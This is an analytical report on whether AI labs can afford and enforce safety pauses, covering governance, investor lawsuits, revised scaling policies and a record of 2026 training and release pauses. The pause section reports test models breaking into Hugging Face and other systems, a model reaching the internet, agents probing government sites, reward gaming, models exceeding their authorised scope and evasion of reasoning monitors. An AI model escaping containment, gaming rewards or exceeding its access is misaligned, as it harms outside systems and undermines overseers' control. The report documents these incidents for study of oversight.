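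That is decent evidence against Weissman's claim. But Kolter's testimony doesn't show which models the committee delayed or for how long, and a delay of a few weeks costs far less than a pause of a year. Managers also hold models back. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

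The committee also has little capacity to find problems for itself, so it depends largely on managers to notice and report them. Its four members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests in July, the company took a week to realise they were responsible, and its system for monitoring their reasoning hadn't been running on those tests. It isn't public whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

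The Foundation also has little independence from the company. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only Foundation director who wasn't also on the company's board, and a second such director was due by late October. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization", even though it has the power to stop a release.

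### Google, Meta and xAI

At the other three developers, a founder or a parent company decides whether to pause. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly three-fifths of the votes at Meta. xAI belongs to SpaceX, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk.

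No outside body can overrule these people on safety, so a pause at any of the three companies would need the agreement of only one or two of them. Investors couldn't stop it, but if those one or two people refused, nobody else inside the company could order it.

### Could shareholders sue?

An investor who lost money in a pause could sue the directors, but would probably lose. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, judges don't second-guess a decision by directors who informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and honestly believed they were acting in the company's interest. Even at an ordinary company, directors could defend a pause as a way to avoid the lawsuits and regulation that a disaster would bring.

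Directors of a public benefit corporation have further protection. Delaware's statute treats a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved the decision. A shareholder who wants to challenge the balance must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. Many funds own that many, so the main obstacle to a challenge is the lenient test.

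Shareholders would have a better case if the company had misled them. If a lab told investors that a new model was on schedule when its leaders had already decided to withhold it, people who bought shares before the truth came out could claim damages under securities law. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning makes such claims harder.

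People outside the company have even less recourse. Not For Private Gain notes that if an ordinary public benefit corporation grossly disregarded its mission, only shareholders could sue. A member of the public who feared an Anthropic model was unsafe couldn't use the balancing duty to demand a pause.

### What directors owe near insolvency

In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a version of the common belief that directors must start putting creditors first once a company is in financial trouble. Such a duty would give a lab's suppliers a legal say over a pause just as its cash ran low.

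The facts of the Clearwire case are unusually close to those of a lab with long compute contracts. Clearwire had agreed to pay for rights to use radio spectrum, but the spectrum market collapsed in 2002 and the company ran out of money. One of the licence holders it owed sued several directors whom Goldman Sachs, the main investor, had placed on the board, arguing that they had owed duties to creditors because Clearwire was insolvent or close to it.

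The court held that creditors can't bring such claims directly against directors, even if the company is insolvent. While a company is only near insolvency, its directors must keep using their judgment to benefit the company and its shareholders. Once it is insolvent, creditors can sue on the company's behalf, and any money they recover goes to the company. In *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2014), a lower Delaware court added that directors of an insolvent company don't have to shut it down to protect what creditors are owed.

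| Condition of the company | For whom directors manage it | Who can sue directors on the company's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent | The company and its shareholders, plus the public purpose in a public benefit corporation | Shareholders |
| Near insolvency | The same | Shareholders |
| Insolvent | The company, for everyone with a claim on its value, now including creditors | Shareholders and creditors |

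Directors could continue a pause while cash ran down, provided they honestly judged it best for the company. Suppliers could still sue the lab for missed payments under their contracts. It is unclear whether OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission would still hold if the company became insolvent, when its remaining value would belong largely to creditors.

A lab that sought bankruptcy protection could ask to drop its compute contracts, leaving the suppliers to claim damages alongside other unsecured creditors. This could help it keep a pause going, but the court and the creditors would then have a say in what the lab sold, and its most valuable asset might be the model it had refused to release. Directors who cared about safety would therefore have a good reason to end a pause, or at least to sell more of the lab's older models, well before bankruptcy.

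### The test of November 2023

OpenAI's board had clear legal authority over its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but it agreed to reinstate him within five days of dismissing him. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design so that OpenAI could resist commercial pressure. They dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had lost their confidence.

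Pressure from investors and employees reversed the board's dismissal of Altman without a court order. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and computing supplier, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them held equity in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and venture capital investors also pressed for his return. Altman came back, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes.

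The staff, Microsoft and investors who pushed OpenAI's board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023 had no vote on the decision. Staff could leave, Microsoft could hire them and provide the computers they needed, and investors could refuse to put in more money. Such groups could do the same if a lab's board ordered a pause. Anthropic's share structure keeps Google and Amazon from voting on its board, but Microsoft was able to influence OpenAI's board without a vote.

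The episode is still an imperfect guide to how a pause would go. The dispute was over whether the board trusted Altman, and a law firm's review in 2024 concluded that neither product safety nor the pace of development had prompted the dismissal. The directors also explained their decision very badly. A board that ordered a pause could publish test results, and staff who agreed with the results might stay. Some might even threaten to leave if the lab refused to pause. Most importantly, the chief executive might want the pause. In 2023 the staff rallied behind a leader whom the board had removed, and they would have much less reason to oppose a pause that their own chief executive had chosen.

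At the time, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen there. He is probably right that outsiders would find it harder to force a decision on Anthropic's founders. But trustees who tried to force a pause would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2023. They would have the formal power, but the founders would have the loyalty of the staff and, if Mowshowitz is right, possibly the votes to overrule them.

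OpenAI's safety committee is in a stronger position than the board was in 2023. Altman left the committee in 2024, though he is a director of the company again. Its powers are now written into agreements with two states, so managers who defied it would risk a lawsuit. It can also halt a release without dismissing anyone, so it needn't provoke the kind of revolt that defeated the old board. And OpenAI now buys computing from several suppliers, so no single one could take over its work as easily as Microsoft might have.

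Other changes favour investors. They now hold ordinary shares in the company and can vote to remove some directors, and OpenAI's bills are far larger than they were in 2023. The committee could probably hold back one model for a few weeks with only the cooperation of the managers who must carry out the order. Holding it back for a year would be much harder, because OpenAI already plans to spend more than it takes in, and the investors who were to cover that gap could decline.

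## Why have labs weakened their pause pledges?

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped promising to keep its finances ready for a pause, about a year before it announced the first of its compute deals worth tens of billions of dollars. The compute bill therefore can't be the whole reason that labs have weakened their pledges. Competition probably mattered more, and so did models getting close to the thresholds.

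### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, used numbered AI Safety Levels. Each level matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards, much as biology laboratories have stricter rules for more dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was at level 2. The policy committed Anthropic to pause if it became able to build more dangerous models before it could meet the safeguards for them.

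Anthropic planned to test models early enough to stop training before they became dangerous. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. The tests were meant to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and Anthropic would repeat them after every fourfold increase. If the danger point were 600 units and the tests triggered at 100, a model tested at 99 units would pass, but it would be tested again at 396, before it reached 600. Once a model triggered the tests, Anthropic would stop training until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place.

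In the policy, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. Its partners would keep the models they already had, so the promise assumed that existing sales would continue. This is the flat-revenue case from the earlier estimates.

The 2023 promise covered Anthropic's plans as well as its cash. If it were still in force, Anthropic would have had to consider, before signing each contract, how it would pay without new models to sell. The promise was also vague. Anthropic never said how long a pause it was preparing for or how much money it would set aside, so it could have claimed to comply while holding quite small reserves.

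In 2023, Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It said it could imagine loosening its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for scaling policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its own policy.

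### The promise on finances disappears

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, replaced Anthropic's promise on finances with a clause headed "Readiness". Under this clause, Anthropic would write procedures for pausing training, practise them, and warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen. Anthropic could do all of this without being able to afford a pause.

Anthropic gave no reason for the removal. In the changelog it mentioned "a number of changes" to its procedural commitments, but the examples it listed were almost all additions, such as new duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer. The promise may have seemed redundant to the people rewriting the policy, since they kept the pledge to pause and a company that must pause presumably has to be able to pay for it. Or they may have expected the bills to grow. The governance commitments in versions 3.0 and 3.4 don't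 contain the promise either.

A footnote in Version 2.0 also added an exception based on competitors' conduct. If another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The emergency exception of 2023 had required a threat of global catastrophe, but this one required only that a rival without equivalent safeguards pose a serious risk.

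Other changes in version 2.0 came from problems with testing. Anthropic reviewed its first year and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area could not establish the sixfold margin. It extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, saying the science wasn't good enough to confidently predict how large the margin should be. These changes weakened the written pledge, but Anthropic had not been able to carry out the original version properly.

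### Changes before Claude Opus 4

A lab can avoid pausing without breaking its promise by changing what counts as adequate safeguards. Anthropic made two such changes in the weeks before 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. If it hadn't defined them, it would have had to stop at level 3. It dropped this commitment in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, and said it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its explanation, repeated in the changelog to version 3.0, is that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups that match the levels.

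Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the release. The security standard for level 3 had required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by its own employees, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

Anthropic argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees would be able to steal it. This is a reasonable argument about the size of the risk, but Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to apply, when a company has the strongest reason to find a requirement unnecessary. The change left the pledge to pause in place but made a pause less likely, because Anthropic had less to finish before the release.

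### What version 3.0 replaced

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic moved the equivalent standards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

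Anthropic kept a duty to delay only in the two situations described earlier. Otherwise it relies on its safety goals and risk reports. In each report it must explain whether it thinks the benefits to the world justify the risks. Under the old policy it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, however large the benefits.

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that crosses a threshold, its safeguards aren't ready, and a rival with weaker safeguards is three months behind. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to pause. Under version 2.2, it would also have had to pause unless it could put equally strong temporary measures in place. But it could have lowered the requirement if the rival was about to cross the threshold too. Under version 3.0, it has no duty to delay, though it would have to explain its decision and might need the extra approvals described earlier.

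Version 3.0 also reversed the effect of uncertainty on Anthropic's obligations. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, it is usually free to continue.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research. In 2024 the threshold covered any model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. It also covered the doubling of the pace of AI progress described earlier, which Anthropic estimated as an increase in effective compute of about 1,000-fold in a year instead of the normal 35-fold. Version 3.0 kept the test of speed but changed the comparison from an entry-level researcher to large, top-tier research teams.

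On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold. Crossing it would not automatically have forced a pause, but Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic was already voluntarily writing reports on that risk.

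Later revisions have both strengthened and weakened the policy. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, on 8 July, it narrowed the research threshold again, so that steady AI progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI doing much of the work. Anthropic told investors in November that the narrower threshold had been met.

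### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0 when it announced the change, and its compute contracts were not among them.

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too little to prove that they were dangerous but enough to stop Anthropic from arguing that they were safe. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that better models are out by the time they finish.
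- The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models reached the higher levels, and would help.
- The highest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

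Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. The company deserves some credit for not doing so, since a quiet redefinition would have attracted less criticism and it had made smaller ones in 2025.

A lab that promises to stop until it has a safeguard nobody can build is promising to stop indefinitely. On the earlier estimates, Anthropic could not pay for an indefinite pause even if its revenue held steady. The compute bill could therefore have influenced the decision to weaken its pledge, even if nobody mentioned it. But a lab with no debts would also hesitate to promise an indefinite pause.

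Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair description of the 2024 version, but it fits the 2023 version less well. The 2023 policy made an exception for a rogue state and a looming catastrophe, and otherwise ruled out using rivals as an excuse to loosen its commitments.

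Karnofsky is right that the board could always change the policy. But if the company can withdraw a pledge whenever keeping it becomes too burdensome, the pledge gives outsiders little assurance, and those who expected more were right to be disappointed. The news outlet Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The general promise has ended, but the headline goes a little too far, since Anthropic still has some duties to delay and can pause whenever it likes.

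Another objection is to Anthropic's claim that a company that paused alone would lose its influence. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which it sets an example on safety and its competitors copy it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build superintelligence faster, and that it could set the same example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic would lose less by pausing than it thinks. It would still lose some customers and some of the money that pays for safety research, and nobody has good evidence on how far behind it could fall before other companies stopped paying attention.

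In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term losses, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI has changed its pledge less than Anthropic has. In its first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It pledged to release a model only if that risk was medium or below, and to continue developing one only if it was high or below.

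In the April 2025 version, OpenAI replaced these scores with the two thresholds described earlier. The practical effect is similar, but OpenAI replaced a fixed ceiling on the remaining risk with its own judgment that it had "sufficiently" minimised the risk. The framework also stopped covering persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs.

The more important change was the clause about careless rivals, which gave OpenAI an option it did not have in 2023. Anthropic had put a very similar exception in its footnote six months earlier.

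Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has moved towards stricter rules, such as the review gates it described in November 2026. As of early December, OpenAI was still rewriting its 2025 framework, which remained in force, so it is too early to tell whether the new version will keep the clause about rivals.

### Were the compute contracts the cause?

If large bills made labs weaken their pledges, the changes should have come around the same time as the contracts. The table below compares the two, using the companies' announcements and the contract terms described earlier.

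| Date | Change to the pledge | Compute deals around that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause and to keep its finances ready | Six days later, Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion and becomes Anthropic's main cloud supplier |
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops the promise on finances and adds an exception for rivals | In November, Amazon agrees to invest another $4 billion |
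| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | In March, OpenAI signs a deal worth up to $11.9 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave; the $300 billion Oracle contract becomes public in September |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Its deals worth tens of billions are still months away |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its general promise to pause | In October and November 2025, it announces deals with Google (tens of billions) and Microsoft ($30 billion); larger Google and Amazon contracts begin in April and May 2026 |
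| April 2026 | Meta drops its promise to stop development | Meta pays for most of its computing from advertising |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI begins a rewrite and describes new checks | OpenAI's plans for 2026 to 2030 reach about $856 billion |

The strongest case that compute commitments helped weaken the pledges is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. It came three months after the company announced its Microsoft deal and two months before its larger contracts with Google and Amazon began. Anthropic must have been negotiating some of these deals while it was rewriting the policy. A board that expected to owe hundreds of billions of dollars would have been reckless to keep an open-ended promise to stop.

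The October 2024 change fits this explanation much less well, because Anthropic's bills were small by present standards when it dropped the promise on finances. Dropping the promise may instead have helped the bills grow. Without it, no rule obliged anyone to ask whether a new contract would leave the company able to pause, so contracts were easier to sign.

Debt alone doesn't explain OpenAI's record either. The lab added its clause about rivals before it signed its largest contract, and it began to tighten its rules in 2026, when its compute commitments were far larger. By then, its own models had broken into another company.

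Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on outside money to pay their suppliers, have both weakened their pledges, Anthropic a great deal and OpenAI somewhat. Google and Meta mostly don't depend on outside money for this. Meta still weakened its pledge, but Google DeepMind's latest version is an improvement, according to the assessment cited earlier. xAI has never clearly promised to stop.

This comparison covers only five labs, so it can't establish much. Self-funded companies face financial pressure too, since Meta's shareholders will want returns on its data centres. Still, Meta's case shows that a lab can weaken its pledge when it is in no danger of running out of money.

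### Other causes

Competition is the explanation best supported by the documents. Anthropic and OpenAI, within six months of each other, both wrote exceptions that apply if rivals are careless. Google DeepMind says the value of its security measures depends on what other companies do. The three companies give much the same reason despite having very different finances.

Labs have an interest in blaming competition, because it sounds more respectable than saying they couldn't afford to pause. Competition was already fierce in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause whatever others did. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it thought this was likely to happen. So competition alone doesn't explain why the pledge lasted until 2026.

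Labs have probably weakened their pledges because their models are nearing the thresholds in them. In 2023 a level 3 model was a prediction. When one arrived in 2025, Anthropic could meet the required safeguards at what it calls "reasonable costs". It dropped the general promise when the next set of safeguards looked much more expensive or impossible. Kydland and Prescott's argument about time inconsistency would predict this reversal even for a company with no debts.

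Unclear tests explain less of Anthropic's decision to weaken its pause pledge than the company suggests. They made the old rule burdensome, because any doubt about a model obliged the company to add safeguards. But Anthropic could have kept the pause for cases where the evidence of danger was clear. It removed the general duty even in those cases, so it must have had another reason. The other two it gave, weak regulation and safeguards that one company can't build, both concern the difficulty of acting alone.

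Weak regulation matters for the same reason. If a law made every developer stop at the same threshold, none would lose its place by stopping. No such law existed in 2023 either, but Anthropic has since become less hopeful of getting one. The few laws that did pass may even have discouraged firm promises. Williams and Freund note that the labs' frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write looser ones. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with such laws, so this incentive probably had little influence on version 3.0.

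These causes are hard to separate from the compute bill. A lab signs large contracts because it is competing, and signing them gives it more to lose by falling behind. Better models also bring in the revenue that persuades suppliers to sign, while moving labs closer to the thresholds in their pledges. The contracts and the weaker pledges would therefore appear at about the same time even if neither caused the other.

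The dates can't show the directors' reasons, and companies plan their spending long before they sign contracts. Anthropic may have dropped the promise on finances in 2024 because it already expected to need far more computing. Board papers or testimony could show this, but none has appeared. In OpenAI's case, Kolter's testimony showed that the company's committee had delayed releases.

Anthropic's behaviour since its share sale offers a little more evidence. In late November 2026, when it owed more than ever, it paused the general release of new models without a clear duty to do so. Its compute bill evidently hasn't stopped it from pausing for a while. But Anthropic hasn't restored its general promise to pause, even though it could now afford a pause of many months.

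Less than three weeks passed between the sale and early December, too little time to rewrite a policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a framework on the speed of AI research by mid-January. If a lack of money made the old promise untenable, the framework would be an obvious place to restore it.

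## What happened when labs did pause in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, testing or releases in 2026, when they owed more for computing than ever before. So a large compute bill doesn't rule out a pause. But most of these pauses lasted only weeks, and none involved withdrawing a model that customers were already using.

The table lists the pauses roughly in order. Neither company has said for every pause whether its safety framework required it, so the answers in that column are judgements based on the rules described earlier.

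| Lab and dates | What stopped | What went on | Length | Trigger | Did the framework require it? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments; most new product features | Sales and apparently training | About a month; longer for features | Flawed environments; rising security risk | No | New review process; most staff back at their old work by early summer |
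| OpenAI, late July to mid-August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Sales, other research, smaller runs | Two weeks | July break-in | Not clearly | Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, to 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | As above | Probably at least 24 days | Break-in; signs that Astra was dangerous | Partly | Run restarted |
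| OpenAI, August | Parts of Astra's development and release | Sales of older models | Up to 27 days after the announcement | Possible Critical cyberattack ability | Yes, in substance | Release on 3 September, with some functions restricted |
| Anthropic, August | Cyberattack tests on unreleased models | Sales | Weeks; shorter for tests inside the company | Unauthorised access during tests | No | Tests resumed by 31 August |
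| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Sales | Several weeks | As above | No | Most training resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Sales | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Arguably | Training resumed after tests and repairs |
| OpenAI, late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of Astra | Open | Poor results in internal tests | Probably | OpenAI shelved the October release |
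| Anthropic, disclosed 26 October | Start of pre-training for a new base model | Sales | More than a month | Risk of theft | No | End date not public |
| Anthropic, November to January | Start of pre-training for its next model | Sales | About two months | No incident, according to Amodei | No clear duty | Due to end in January |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | General release of new advanced models | Sales of existing models | Open | Safety improvements | No clear duty | Still in force in early December |

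### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI hasn't named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided one workload at a time what else could resume.

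OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Customers could still use OpenAI's products, and smaller training runs continued.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It hasn't said when the hold began, but if it began with the two-week halt, which was over by 18 August, it lasted at least 24 days. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold didn't delay Astra itself. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

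OpenAI's delay of Astra is the closest example of a conditional pause pledge being carried out. On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. It paused part of the model's development and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra, and on 18 August many of those workloads had yet to meet them. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI acted on this rule when it only suspected that Astra was one, though it could have waited until it reached a firm conclusion on 1 September.

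The delay was short, though. OpenAI declared in a single announcement that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI had never published a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was a delay.

OpenAI did publish some results from the extra work. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, tested without the safeguards it has when customers use it, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and wanted to sell the model. Astra also still complied with about one in twelve of the attempts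 to trick it, so OpenAI still relies on its other filters and monitoring.

In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She thinks labs should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than wait for a fixed period. Axios was less sure that labs would take that time, partly because of market pressure. It also noted that several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, so their successors would make the decisions about later pauses.

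### September

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This halt was broader than the one in August. The Press Trust of India reported at the time that the September halt also covered evaluations and any other training of OpenAI's most capable models.

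The Associated Press instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. Both accounts may be right, because OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity at the time. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI also may not have chosen this pause freely. It had classed Astra as Critical three weeks earlier, so its framework required adequate safeguards during Astra's development. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that those safeguards were adequate if a research model could reach the internet by accident. It presented the pause as a response to the incident, but continuing might have broken its own framework.

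OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access. It said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI therefore seems to have ended the pause because it had finished a set of tests and repairs, which is roughly what Toner recommended.

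Outsiders had little chance to check this. OpenAI didn't announce that training had resumed until 23 October, more than three weeks later. The day before the announcement, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

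OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence about pause pledges than the halts in training, because OpenAI held back a model it planned to sell within weeks over test results. The sacrifice was still modest, because customers already had an Astra model that had been on sale for less than a month.

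### Anthropic's spring and summer

Anthropic had slowed some of its work months before the summer's incidents, but it didn't describe this publicly until the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, it noticed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared.

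A larger problem followed in the spring, when Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating. Others had accidentally trained models on the models' own written reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it may teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before using them again.

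Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these moves together with the later pauses, but Anthropic says most of the security work came before the July incidents, so it was not a response to public embarrassment over them.

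In early August, Axios suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading lab to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyberattack concerns. OpenAI may well have been the first to commit publicly, but Anthropic had already taken researchers off model training to strengthen its security.

Anthropic paused cyberattack tests in the summer after finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. It stopped outside testers from running them on unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. Before the outside tests resumed, it asked testers to isolate their systems, check that each task could be solved, state clearly what was off limits, and monitor every run.

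Over the same period, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor that could intervene while a model was acting. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that pausing the use of faulty training environments can prevent real harm. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that its earlier checks had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of the models Anthropic sells, behaved much less badly. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments contributed to its own incidents, but doesn't think they are the only cause of such behaviour.

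### Anthropic's delays around the share sale

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of pause in its prospectus on 26 October. It had delayed pre-training of a new base model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The headline is misleading, because Anthropic told investors it had postponed the start of training. A lab that starts late can keep using its machines for other work, whereas stopping a run halfway leaves them set up for a job they can no longer do.

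Labs build a series of products on each base model, so a month's delay to one could hold up several later releases. Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The company had a strong reason to avoid such a delay just before selling shares, and an equally strong reason under securities law to disclose one if it happened.

Amodei said no safety incident had caused the postponement of pre-training from November to January, which may concern the same model or a different one. The pause on general releases that began on 30 November is probably more expensive, because Anthropic gives up sales of models it could otherwise offer. Eleven days earlier, when the shares began trading, Amodei had said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times), and the release pause was an early sign that he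 meant it.

The pause also counts against a prediction by Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus in October and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He thought it would let in outside evaluators but otherwise act only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic stopped releasing new models, apparently without waiting for other labs. But Mowshowitz may still be right about pauses long enough for rivals to overtake it.

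### What the computers did in the meantime

Neither company has said how much its unused computing cost. OpenAI came closest, saying that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a lab left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, it would waste 33.6 million chip-hours, or about $100 million. Leaving them idle for 24 days would waste about $173 million. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November, so it could afford either loss.

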